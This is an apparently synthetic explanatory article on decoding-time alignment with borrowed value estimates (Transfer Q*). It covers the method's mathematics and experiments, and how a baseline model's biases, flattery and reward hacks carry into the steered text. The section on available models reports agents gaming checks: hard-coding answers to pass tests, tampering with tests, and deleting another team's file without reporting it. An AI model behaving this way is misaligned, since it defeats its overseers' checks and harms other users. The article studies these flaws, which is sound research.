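# How a baseline model's flaws carry over when its value estimates steer toward a new reward

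## Borrowed value estimates and the flaws they may carry

Decoding-time alignment fits a language model's output to a goal without changing the model's weights. At each step, it raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others, based on an estimate of how good the finished response will be. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, updates billions of parameters and is impossible for anyone who can see a model's output probabilities but cannot change its weights. Decoding-time alignment avoids both problems if good estimates are available.

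Good value estimates for a new reward are usually unavailable, because they require a model that already writes well by that standard. One remedy is to borrow estimates from a baseline model already aligned with a different reward. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the main method of this kind. Borrowing saves a training run, but the baseline model has its own faults, which might include a habit of flattery, a trick that raised its old score, or a kind of answer that it never gives. Few experiments have directly tested which of these faults reach the newly steered text, or how. Parts of the answer follow from the mathematics of steering, and others rest on measurements of language models. Some come only from neighbouring fields, such as reinforcement learning in games and robotics, which provide weaker evidence.

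### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one and appends it, repeating this until it samples a token that marks the end of the response. Chakraborty and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for sequential decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next token z, and the next state is always s with z appended. A policy, written π, is any rule that gives probabilities for the next action, so a language model is a policy.

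Every token earns zero reward until the response y is complete, when a function r(x, y) scores all of y as an answer to the prompt x. A mistake in the first sentence therefore doesn't affect the reward until the response ends, so steering requires predicting the final score from a partial response.

The scoring function is usually itself a trained model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to many such choices. In the common design that Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes, the reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

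1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves these chances the same. The scores are a proxy for human judgement, and Wu lists overfitting, bias and reward hacking among the weaknesses of trained reward models.

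With a reward model in hand, developers can train a language model to score well on it, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training for score alone could push the model into odd text that happens to score highly, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before alignment. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution:

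π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Under this formula, the aligned model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one response scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.2. The formula is proved for the ideal optimum, which a real training run only approximates. This gap matters later because some ways of borrowing value estimates assume the formula holds exactly.

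The baseline model π_B supplies the value estimates. Its developers aligned it with the baseline reward r_B. Someone now wants to steer toward a target reward r_T, which may also be an imperfect measure of what people want.

### The value of an unfinished response

Steering requires a score for each candidate token, and the natural choice is the reward that the finished response will earn, which depends on which policy generates the rest. The value of a policy, Q^π(s, z), is the expected final reward if the next token is z and the policy π generates everything after it. The best achievable value, Q*(s, z), is the highest that any policy could reach from the same point. Because appending a token involves no chance, Q* is the reward of the best possible completion that starts with z, however unlikely a model is to write it.

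Values under the reference model can differ enough from Q* to reverse the ranking of two choices. In a simplified example, a tenant writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" The law on deposits varies from place to place. The model first either gives general advice, which earns 0.5 whatever its wording, or begins a question. If it begins a question, it then asks either where the tenant lives, which earns 1, or something idle, which earns 0. Suppose that the reference model, once it has begun a question, asks the useful one 20% of the time. Under that model, beginning a question is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 for advice. Under Q*, beginning a question is worth 1, because the best policy would always ask the useful one, so it ranks above advice even though the reward and the first token are the same in both cases.

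If a model aligned with this same reward at β = 0.5 finishes the response, the formula above implies that it asks the useful question about 65% of the time, so the estimated value of a question is 0.65. This is below Q* but still ranks the two openings correctly. An earlier method called controlled decoding takes its estimates from the reference model, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that using an aligned model brings them closer to Q*. Their argument is clearest when the aligned model's reward is the same as the target reward. If the two differ, the aligned model may finish responses worse, by the target's standard, than the reference model would.

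Once each candidate has a value, the steering rule turns values into probabilities:

new probability of z ∝ prior(z|s) × exp(Q(s, z)/α).

The steering rule has the same form as the formula for the aligned model, but applies to one token at a time. Like that formula, it gives the exact solution to a penalised problem, in this case maximising the expected value minus α times the divergence from the prior. The prior is the model whose token probabilities steering starts from. Chakraborty and colleagues use the reference model as the prior in their ideal rule and the baseline in their algorithm, and this switch itself affects what the steered text inherits.

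The steering strength is 1/α, so a smaller α gives the values more influence. Suppose the prior begins a question 30% of the time in the tenant's case. The table gives that probability after steering.

| Value estimate | α = 1 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's value (question 0.2, advice 0.5) | 24% | 11% |
| Best achievable value (question 1, advice 0.5) | 41% | 76% |

With gentle steering, the wrong estimate costs some useful questions. With strong steering it nearly abolishes them.

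### Three ways to borrow a critic

A critic is anything that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, and a borrowed critic comes from a model aligned with a reward other than the target. There are three ways to borrow a critic, and they differ in how much of the old reward carries over.

The most direct way to estimate the baseline's value under the target reward, Q^{π_B}, is to let the baseline finish the text. For each candidate token, the method appends the token to the text so far, samples many continuations from the baseline, scores each completed response with r_T, and averages the scores. Transfer Q* builds on this idea. The old reward r_B affects the estimate only through the continuations, because the baseline writes the kind of text that r_B favoured. Each step of the response requires full continuations for every candidate, which takes a lot of computation, so in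 practice the method considers only a few likely tokens.

It is cheaper to read a score off the baseline's probabilities. Rearranging the formula for the aligned model gives

r_B(x, y) = β log(π_B(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between them. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can therefore compute a score, the implicit reward, without a reward model or sampling. But this score measures r_B, or more exactly whatever the alignment run trained into the baseline, so it helps toward r_T only as far as it agrees with r_T or someone corrects for the difference. The identity holds for complete responses, and applying it to unfinished ones requires further argument.

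If the developers kept the baseline's trained value network, it can also be reused as a critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, trains this second network alongside the language model to predict the final reward from partial text. Not every baseline has one. Wu notes that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, replaces the value network with the average reward of several sampled responses. A baseline's value network learned to predict r_B on text the baseline was writing, so both the old reward and the baseline's old habits shaped it. Further training on r_T can change the network, but how completely is an empirical question.

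### What a lender may pass on

Suppose the baseline's developers collected comparisons from raters who read quickly and tended to pick responses that opened with a compliment or looked complete. The resulting baseline greets a tenant with "What a thoughtful question!" and then gives confident advice without asking where the tenant lives, so the advice may rest on another country's law. A housing charity now borrows this baseline's value estimates to steer a model toward r_T, a reward for advice that is correct and applies to the person asking. This example is enough to distinguish three kinds of flaw.

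A bias is a systematic preference for some responses that the intended objective does not justify. For example, r_B is biased if it gives a response an extra point just for opening with praise, because praise does not help recover a deposit. A reward, a model's token probabilities and a critic can each be biased, and all three may share the same bias.

A reward hack is behaviour that scores well on a reward without serving what the reward was meant to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it for AI agents as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". In the example, the baseline hacks r_B when it uses compliments to make up for poor advice, exploiting a bias in the preference. If r_T gives no credit for praise, the hack no longer raises the score, and steering may gradually remove the remaining habit. If r_T has the same weakness, steering will reward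 the hack again.

A blind spot is something missing from the baseline's responses. The baseline almost never asks a clarifying question, so its continuations contain almost none, and a critic trained on its responses has little basis for scoring one. Blind spots are harder to notice than biases or hacks. Anyone who reads the tenant's reply can see the compliment, but readers have to think of the clarifying question themselves to notice that it is missing.

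### Flaws in the models now available

This matters because the models whose value estimates could be borrowed do have such flaws, at least when it comes to reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

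Cheating here covers more than fooling a grader. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The margins of error Faisal gives are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in ranking therefore mean little, though margins this wide could not account for the difference between 1% and 60%.

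The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also reports that agents write fixed answers into their code to pass automated tests, or tamper with the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search its own evaluations for cheating. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases.

These tests measured language models doing tasks themselves, and none used one model's value estimates to steer another. They are therefore evidence about how common flawed lenders are, but not about how much a borrower takes over. The test in Faisal's report included four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models are the easiest to borrow from, since reading off an implicit reward requires full access to token probabilities. In this small sample, they were not the models that cheated least.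 They cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, while the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

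## Transfer Q*, the main method for steering with another reward's model

Transfer Q* addresses a weakness in Controlled Decoding, the earlier method that steers with the reference model's values. In the tenant's case, a clarifying question had a value of only 0.2 under that model, so Controlled Decoding favoured general advice. Chakraborty and colleagues kept the steering rule but changed the model that finishes the responses.

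### Controlled Decoding

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues trained a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the final reward from a partial response. They give two training methods, which both aim to estimate the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest. The first samples complete responses from the reference model and trains the scorer to predict each response's final reward from every point in it. The second uses the fact that a partial response's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards of its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. This lets the scorer learn from stored responses written by another source.

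The scorer can steer single tokens or whole blocks of text. In the blockwise version, the reference model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens each, and the method continues from the one with the highest predicted reward. Blockwise steering worked better than token-by-token steering. With response length as the reward, choosing among 6 blocks gave about the same length and the same divergence from the reference model as choosing among 50 complete responses. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering gained little, while blockwise steering gained a lot, though less than selection among complete responses. The scorer was fairly inaccurate on these qualities. It scored the preferred response higher in about 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from.

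Mudgal and colleagues also took scorers trained for one language model and used them, without retraining, on two others from the same family. The scorers did about as well as selection among complete responses. In another experiment, they applied a scorer to a model already tuned on human preferences, and 8 blocks achieved what took 32 with the untuned model. So a scorer can still work when moved to another language model. But the reward stayed the same throughout, so these experiments provide no evidence about what happens when the reward a scorer was trained on conflicts with the new one.

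Mudgal and colleagues prove that steering with the reference model's values is optimal when the steered model picks only the next token and the reference model writes the rest, so using those values isn't quite a mistake. In real use, however, the steered model writes the later tokens too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the ideal score of a partial response as its expected quality under the policy that continues it. By that definition, the steered model itself should finish the text, but each of its continuations would need steering in turn. Transfer Q* uses an aligned model instead, because it may write more like the steered model than the reference model does.

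### Direct transfer

In direct transfer, the baseline reward and the target reward are the same, r_B = r_T. The value estimate, TQ*(s, z), is then the average target reward of the baseline's continuations after s and z, and nothing needs training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* lists such sampled continuations as the option to use when learned value estimates are unreliable.

A lower β brings the estimate closer to Q*. In the tenant's case, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the estimated value of a question from 0.65 to 0.97, where the best achievable value is 1. The reference model must already give the best completion some probability, because the alignment formula only multiplies the reference model's probabilities.

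A baseline aligned with the right reward already writes fairly well, but β limited how far training could go. Steering can take it further by applying the same reward again, at a strength the user chooses.

### Indirect transfer

Indirect transfer covers r_B ≠ r_T, the case that matters for inherited flaws. Here the baseline's continuations show how a model pursuing the old reward would finish the text. Chakraborty and colleagues correct for this by writing out the formula for the aligned model twice, once for each reward, with the same reference model and the same β. Dividing one by the other cancels the reference model:

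π_T(y|x) ∝ π_B(y|x) exp((r_T(x, y) − r_B(x, y))/β).

π_T is the model that alignment with the target reward would have produced. Nobody has trained it, but its probabilities follow from the baseline's and from two reward scores. Its value estimates follow as well, by importance sampling: draw continuations from the baseline, multiply each one's target reward by an importance weight w proportional to exp((r_T − r_B)/β), and average.

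Suppose the old reward gives the idle question 1, because it sounds friendly, and the useful question 0. At β = 0.5, a baseline that has begun a question then asks the useful one only about 3% of the time. Averaging its continuations without weights gives a question a value of 0.03, which is worse than the reference model's 0.2. The weights multiply each useful question by about 20 and each idle one by about 0.36, which raises the estimate to 0.65, the value under a model aligned with the target at the same β. Because the correction depends on about 3 continuations in every 100, estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next.

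*One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, without using language models. Values carried over naively from one task to another are misleading because they depend on what happens later in the old task. Reweighting can correct this mismatch.

The derivation assumes that the baseline is the exact optimum for a known r_B at a known β. Suppose training left the baseline with a habit that r_B doesn't reward, such as ending every answer with a proverb. The weight depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the habit stays in the reweighted continuations. In theory, indirect transfer therefore removes flaws that came from the old reward but not other flaws from the baseline's training.

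### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 takes as inputs the baseline, the target reward, the number of candidate tokens k and the steering parameter α. For indirect transfer, it also needs the baseline reward to compute the weights. It then repeats the following steps until the response ends.

1. Take the prompt and the text so far as the current state s.
2. Draw k candidate tokens from the baseline's most likely next tokens.
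3. For each candidate z, let the baseline finish the response and score the result with r_T.
4. If r_B = r_T, use that score as the value TQ*(s, z). Otherwise multiply it by the importance weight w first.
5. Give each candidate the total TQ*(s, z)/α + log π_B(z|s).
6. Append the candidate with the highest total.

Step 6 follows the version in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings, whereas the preprint samples a token from the steered probabilities. The published rule can earn less reward than the unsteered baseline. Suppose the baseline begins a question 10% of the time and otherwise gives advice, and a question earns a reward of 1 while advice earns 0.5. At α = 1, advice has the higher total, so the published rule always gives advice and earns 0.5. The baseline would earn 0.55 on average because it sometimes asks a question.

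Step 5 of Algorithm 1 includes the baseline's token probabilities, π_B, in the score whether or not the rewards differ. The equations for indirect transfer instead keep the steered model close to π_T. The old reward can therefore also influence the text through π_B, which the importance weight does not adjust.

Algorithm 1 defines the weight w as a ratio of probabilities but gives no method for computing it, so anyone who reimplements indirect transfer has to supply one. The weight compares how likely π_T and π_B are to write a particular continuation after s and z, so its normaliser differs from one candidate token to the next. One can estimate the normaliser by averaging exp((r_T − r_B)/β) over several continuations, but Algorithm 1, as printed, draws only one per candidate. The average then equals its only term, so the weight comes out as 1 and the correction vanishes. Dropping the normaliser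 is no better, because in the tenant's case one useful question would then count as 7.4 on a reward scale that stops at 1.

With k = 10 and one continuation per candidate, the baseline must generate about 200,000 discarded tokens to produce a 200-token response. Token-by-token Controlled Decoding calls its prefix scorer once per token, but requires training the scorer first.

### Theorem 1

Chakraborty and colleagues prove two bounds and state that their analysis covers direct transfer. One bound limits the suboptimality gap, which is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the steered model:

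gap ≤ β · KL(π*‖π_ref) − α · h.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and π* is the policy that always writes the highest-scoring response. The quantity h, which is never negative, adds up how far steering moves the probabilities from the baseline's at each token.

The proof first compares the baseline with π*. By assumption, the baseline maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, so π* can't score higher on that penalised measure. The baseline's expected reward therefore falls short of the best by at most β · KL(π*‖π_ref). The proof then compares the steered model with the baseline. At each token, steering must raise the expected reward by at least α times the divergence it causes, because otherwise leaving the baseline's probabilities unchanged would be better. Adding this up over the response gives the term −α · h.

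The comparison with π* fails when the rewards differ, because a baseline that maximises r_B has a bounded shortfall on r_B but not necessarily on r_T. The comparison between the steered model and the baseline is more robust because it doesn't use r_B. If the values are exact and unweighted, and the model samples from the steered probabilities, the steered text is on average at least as good as the baseline's under r_T, whatever reward the baseline was trained on. This guarantee is modest, because the baseline may do very poorly on r_T. The importance weight breaks this part of the argument, because the values then describe π_T while the prior is still π_B. The full proof would apply to an idealised indirect transfer that used π_T for both the values and the prior, but Algorithm 1 doesn't implement this.

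Even for direct transfer, the bound is often too loose to be informative. If a single response is best, KL(π*‖π_ref) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model writes exactly that response. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, so no gap can exceed 1. The table gives β · KL(π*‖π_ref) when the reference model gives the tokens of the best response an average probability of one half.

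| β | Best response of 20 tokens | Best response of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 34.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Any entry above 1 exceeds the whole reward range. For the 100-token response, the term drops below 1 only when β is below about 0.014. Subtracting α · h can't bring the larger entries below 1, because α · h is at most the improvement over the baseline, which is at most 1. The limit on β scales with the reward range, so it would be ten times as large for a reward that runs from 0 to 10.

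The other bound limits how far the steered model moves from the reference model:

KL(steered‖π_ref) ≤ (1/β + T/α) · r_max,

where T is the number of tokens and r_max the highest possible reward. For β = 0.1, α = 1, T = 100 and r_max = 1, the limit is 110. Mudgal and colleagues kept their own experiments below a divergence of 10, because they regarded models beyond that point as showing significant signs of overfitting to the reward. Theorem 1 therefore allows a steered model to go far into the region where they expected trouble.

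### Experiments on direct transfer

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six setups, with k = 10 and α = 1. Each setup combined a reference model, a reward model and a version of the reference model tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on choices between pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The tuned models were from the Zephyr, Pythia, Starling and Tulu families and had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompts came from the public preference datasets UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Berkeley Nectar.

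Zephyr was the baseline in three of the setups, each with a reward model built on a different network. Zephyr can't be the exact optimum for all three reward models unless their rewards are equivalent. In practice, "direct" seems to mean that the baseline and the reward model are tied to the same preference data, which is a weaker condition than the equality in the theorem.

Transfer Q* achieved the highest average reward in every setup, up to 1.45 times that of Controlled Decoding. But Controlled Decoding's code wasn't available, so Chakraborty and colleagues compared against their own approximation, which lacked the trained scorer. The ratio is also hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a ratio is meaningful only for gains over some fixed starting point.

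The charts do use such a starting point. They show

(method's average reward − reference model's average) / (Transfer Q*'s average − reference model's average).

On this scale, the reference model is always at 0 and Transfer Q* is always at 1. The bars show how the methods rank and what fraction of Transfer Q*'s gain each of the others achieved. They don't show whether that gain was large, because a gain of 0.1 points would look the same as a gain of 10 points.

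To get a judgement that didn't come from the reward model, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses to 300 prompts. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 for relevance, accuracy and insight. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Transfer Q* won or tied. ARGS is a decoding method that adjusts each token's probability by the reward model's score for the text so far, without considering how the text might continue.

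| Rival | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Berkeley Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the reference model | 86.67 | 72.00 | 75.34 |
| The DPO model alone | 70.67 | 77.34 | 70.00 |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.00 | 71.33 | 74.00 |
| Reduced Controlled Decoding | 66.67 | 65.34 | 67.34 |

Counting ties as wins makes the method under test look better. Against the reduced Controlled Decoding on UltraFeedback, Transfer Q* lost on 33% of prompts. If another 33% were ties, the two methods were level. With 300 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. Still, the direction is the same in all twelve comparisons, and the results against the DPO model suggest that steering improved on the baseline. This is reasonable evidence for direct transfer, the only kind GPT-4 rated.

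Chakraborty and colleagues also varied k and α, and reported that k = 10 with α = 1 gave the most diverse and coherent text. They measured only those two qualities, so the test doesn't show how the reward, or any flaw, changes with steering strength. The effect of α = 1 also depends on the reward model, because a reward with a wider range steers harder at the same α.

### Experiments on indirect transfer

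Chakraborty and colleagues ran two groups of indirect experiments. In the synthetic group, they made new target rewards by altering the source reward model, for instance by setting many of the weights in its last layer to zero. They made two of these targets on UltraFeedback and two on Berkeley Nectar. The other group used real reward swaps, with a Mistral-7B source and a Gemma-7B target on UltraFeedback, and a Pythia-6.9B source and a 3-billion-parameter Llama target on HH-RLHF.

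Transfer Q* had the highest average target reward in all of these tests. For the synthetic group, the paper also reports a run without the importance weight, as if the baseline had already been aligned with the target, and calls the result "subpar". The paper's most useful finding on inheritance is therefore that uncorrected continuations from the baseline give worse guidance when the old reward differs from the new one, as the tenant example would predict. The finding comes from language models, though with artificial targets, and the average reward doesn't show which features of the text made the difference.

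A synthetic target shares nearly all of its network with the source. The last layer only combines features that the earlier layers compute, so any quality those features don't capture is missing from both source and target. If the source network doesn't distinguish the right country's law from the wrong one's, no target made by thinning its last layer will either, and neither score will reflect the error. These tests can therefore show adaptation to a reweighted set of the same features, but not whether steering overcomes errors that neither score reflects.

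The real swaps avoid this problem, but each changes the scoring network and not the dataset, and neither has a stated change of goal, such as from helpfulness to brevity. The UltraFeedback swap also closely resembles one of the six direct setups, which used the same dataset, the same reference model and a Gemma-7B reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues plot the distributions of source and target scores as evidence that the two rewards differ, and the distributions are far apart in the HH-RLHF swap. But a constant offset between two reward models would separate the distributions without changing any preference, and it would cancel when the weights are normalised. A better measure would be how often the two models rank a pair of responses differently.

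A more serious limit is that the target reward, r_T, both steered the text and scored it. If r_T overrates confident answers, steering produces more of them and the average reward rises, which is then counted as success. The score would also hide any inherited flaw that r_T doesn't penalise. For example, if the baseline opens with flattery and r_T neither rewards nor penalises it, the flattery persists without lowering the score. A high average target reward shows that the method optimises r_T well, but it is weak evidence that the responses are good and almost no evidence about which of the baseline's faults they contain.

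One of the samples that Chakraborty and colleagues print illustrates this. Asked for the next number in 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, Transfer Q* states that each term is three times the one before, which already fails at 14. The correct rule is to double and add 2, giving 126. Both rival methods also got it wrong, and on another prompt Transfer Q* gave working code for converting 31 to binary while ARGS produced a list of unrelated exercises. A single sample proves little, but this one looks like a good answer, with a named pattern, a formula and defined symbols, even though its main claim is false. We can't tell from the average rewards how common such answers are.

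### Satisficing alignment and the missing replication

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses Transfer Q* as a component in a method called SITAlign. It takes from the economist Herbert Simon the idea of satisficing: people often pursue one main goal and ask only that others reach an acceptable level. SITAlign maximises a primary reward while keeping the expected value of each secondary reward above a threshold. The steered probability of a token is

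new probability of z ∝ π_B(z|s) exp((Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … + λ_N Q_N)/α),

where Q_i is the Transfer Q* estimate for reward i. The multiplier λ_i is zero when its threshold is met with room to spare, and it grows as the constraint tightens.

Each experiment took a baseline aligned with one reward and added a second reward. One helpful model had to reach a threshold for harmlessness, another had to reach one for humour, and a model tuned for summary quality had to reach one for faithfulness to the source text. GPT-4 compared the results with the baseline's responses, rating the old and new qualities separately. With the harmlessness threshold set so that SITAlign won or tied half the comparisons on that quality, its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of a rival method that maximises a weighted mix of rewards. SITAlign did better than the rival on the old qualities but worse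 on the new ones, as expected from a design that uses the new reward only as a constraint.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* comes closest in print to an independent check on indirect transfer, because its judge was a different model from the reward that steered the text, but it still falls some way short. Its main algorithm leaves out the importance weight, although the baseline had a different reward from the new target, and the weighted formula appears only in an appendix. If the experiments followed the main algorithm, they tested the variant that did poorly for Chakraborty and colleagues. The paper's performance guarantee adapts their proof and keeps its assumption that the baseline was aligned with the reward in question. The judge, GPT-4, wasn't fully independent either, because its ratings also determined the thresholds.

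No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the reward swaps with and without the weight and had people or an unrelated model judge the text, though a small one would be easy to miss. The published evidence for indirect transfer therefore still consists of average target-reward scores from 2024.

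## Flaws carried by the baseline's token probabilities

Algorithm 1 scores each candidate token by its value estimate divided by α, plus the logarithm of its probability under the baseline. Better value estimates improve only the first term, so the baseline's tendencies still affect the steered text through the second term, even when every estimate is exact.

To see how much gets through, take two candidate tokens, a and b, after the same text s. Dividing one steered probability by the other cancels the normalising constant, and taking logarithms gives

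log(p(a)/p(b)) = log(π_B(a|s)/π_B(b|s)) + (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/α,

where p is the probability after steering. The left side is the log-odds of a against b. Steering starts from the baseline's log-odds and adds the difference in value, divided by α. This follows exactly from the steering rule, whatever model or reward is involved.

Suppose the reference model opens its reply to the tenant with a compliment 10% of the time and the baseline does so 60% of the time. The table shows the rate after steering at α = 1.

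| Target's value for a compliment, relative to none | Baseline as prior | Reference model as prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 60% | 10% |
| −1 | 36% | 4% |
| −2.6 | 10% | 0.8% |
| +1 (shares the taste) | 80% | 23% |

Flaws that the new reward neither favors nor penalizes are the hard case, and probably a common one. The housing charity built its reward to measure correct advice and may never have thought about compliments. Stronger steering doesn't help, because zero divided by any α is still zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training. If two responses earn equal rewards, alignment leaves their relative probability where the reference model had it, however weak the penalty on deviation.

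The figure of 2.6 is the natural logarithm of 13.5, the factor by which alignment with the old reward raised the odds of a compliment (from 1:9 to 3:2). The target has to undo exactly what the earlier alignment did. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version for models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. The penalty that restores the reference model's rate of agreement, while otherwise changing the aligned model as little as possible, is the logarithm of the factor by which alignment raised the odds of agreement, converted into units of reward. They also found that on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones.

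Many rewards can't produce a penalty of 2.6. If r_T runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible penalty is 1, so at α = 1 compliments never fall below 36%. Reducing them to 10% would take an α of 0.38 or less, and steering that hard also magnifies any errors in the values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, propose stretching the reward instead. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one otherwise. A one-point preference for neutrality leaves 77% of answers left-leaning, while a three-point preference leaves 31%. They prove that, for a reward confined to a fixed range, the best shape gives the maximum to every response above a certain quality and zero to every response below it. Stretching can't help, however, if r_T gives a reply the same score with and without the compliment.

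A target reward may also share the baseline's preferences, for instance because both come from the same pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models partly inherit the values of the pretrained model they come from.

All these percentages assume that the model samples from the steered probabilities. The conference version of Algorithm 1 instead appends the highest-scoring candidate, so a habit found in most replies would appear in all of them. If the target reward neither favors nor penalizes compliments, opening with one scores 0.4 higher in log-odds than opening without one, and every reply does so. A penalty of 0.5 would outweigh that difference and remove the compliment from every reply.

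### Two rewards at once

The same algebra applies to complete responses. If the baseline is the exact optimum for r_B, substituting its formula into a tilt by r_T gives

π_B(y|x) exp(r_T(x, y)/α) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r_B(x, y)/β + r_T(x, y)/α).

The steered model therefore optimizes for the sum r_B/β + r_T/α. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, one point of the old reward r_B counts as much as ten points of the new reward r_T. A low β helps in direct transfer, but it gives the old reward more weight when the two rewards differ.

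The identity still holds when training is imperfect if the implicit reward replaces r_B. The baseline's habit of closing with a proverb then counts as part of the old reward, even if r_B never gave proverbs a higher reward.

Similarly, in training, developers sometimes align a model, make the result the new reference and align again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k such rounds with one reward equal a single round at β/k, because the tilts from each round add up. In experiments, the reward model's score matched this result, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a single round at lower β, which the algebra doesn't explain. The sum of rewards is therefore a good guide to what steering optimises, but a less certain guide to the quality of the text.

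For Transfer Q*, the sum is approximate. Token-by-token steering reproduces the whole-response formula if a token's value is α times the logarithm of the average of exp(r_T/α) over the baseline's continuations. Transfer Q* instead uses the plain average of r_T, which gives less weight to rare good endings. If the useful question appears in 20% of the continuations from the tenant's model, the plain average is 0.2. At α = 0.25, the logarithmic formula gives 0.62, which is high enough to rank a question above general advice with a value of 0.5.

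### Multi-objective decoding

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), Shi, Chen and colleagues add rewards in this way on purpose. Their method, multi-objective decoding, takes several models that developers aligned with different rewards from the same reference model. It raises each model's probability for a token to a chosen power, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product. If the powers w₁, w₂ and so on sum to 1, the product for a complete response is

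π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … ∝ π_ref exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β).

With three models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' weights. It did worse than a model retrained on the combined reward when the goals were harmlessness and humour. Shi and colleagues also prove that the loss from imperfect models is at most proportional to the largest error in any response's log-probability. Errors add up over tokens, so this bound becomes loose for long responses.

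One of their experiments comes close to measuring how a flaw passes through token probabilities. They combined a coding model, which produced toxic text in 5% of cases on the Toxigen benchmark, with two general models at 0% and 1.1%. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, toxicity fell to 0.58%, compared with the 3.9% that a weighted average would predict, and the coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1. With equal weights, toxicity fell almost to zero, but the coding score dropped to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone. Toxicity probably fell because the method multiplies the models' token probabilities, so a single model that gives a word a very low probability can suppress it.

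A target reward can seldom change the odds between two tokens as much as a second model, which can change them a thousandfold. If r_T runs from 0 to 1 and α = 1, the reward can change them by a factor of at most 2.7. The coding model also came from ordinary supervised training and was smaller than the other two, so the theorem does not cover this result.

### Equation 17 and Algorithm 1

For indirect transfer, Equation 17 in the paper by Chakraborty and colleagues uses π_T, the hypothetical model aligned with the target, as the prior, while Algorithm 1 uses the baseline. These two choices imply different objectives when applied to whole responses.

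| Prior | What the steered model pursues | Compliments if r_T is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | r_T/α | 10% |
| Baseline (Algorithm 1) | r_B/β + r_T/α | 60% |
| π_T (Equation 17) | r_T/β + r_T/α | 10% |

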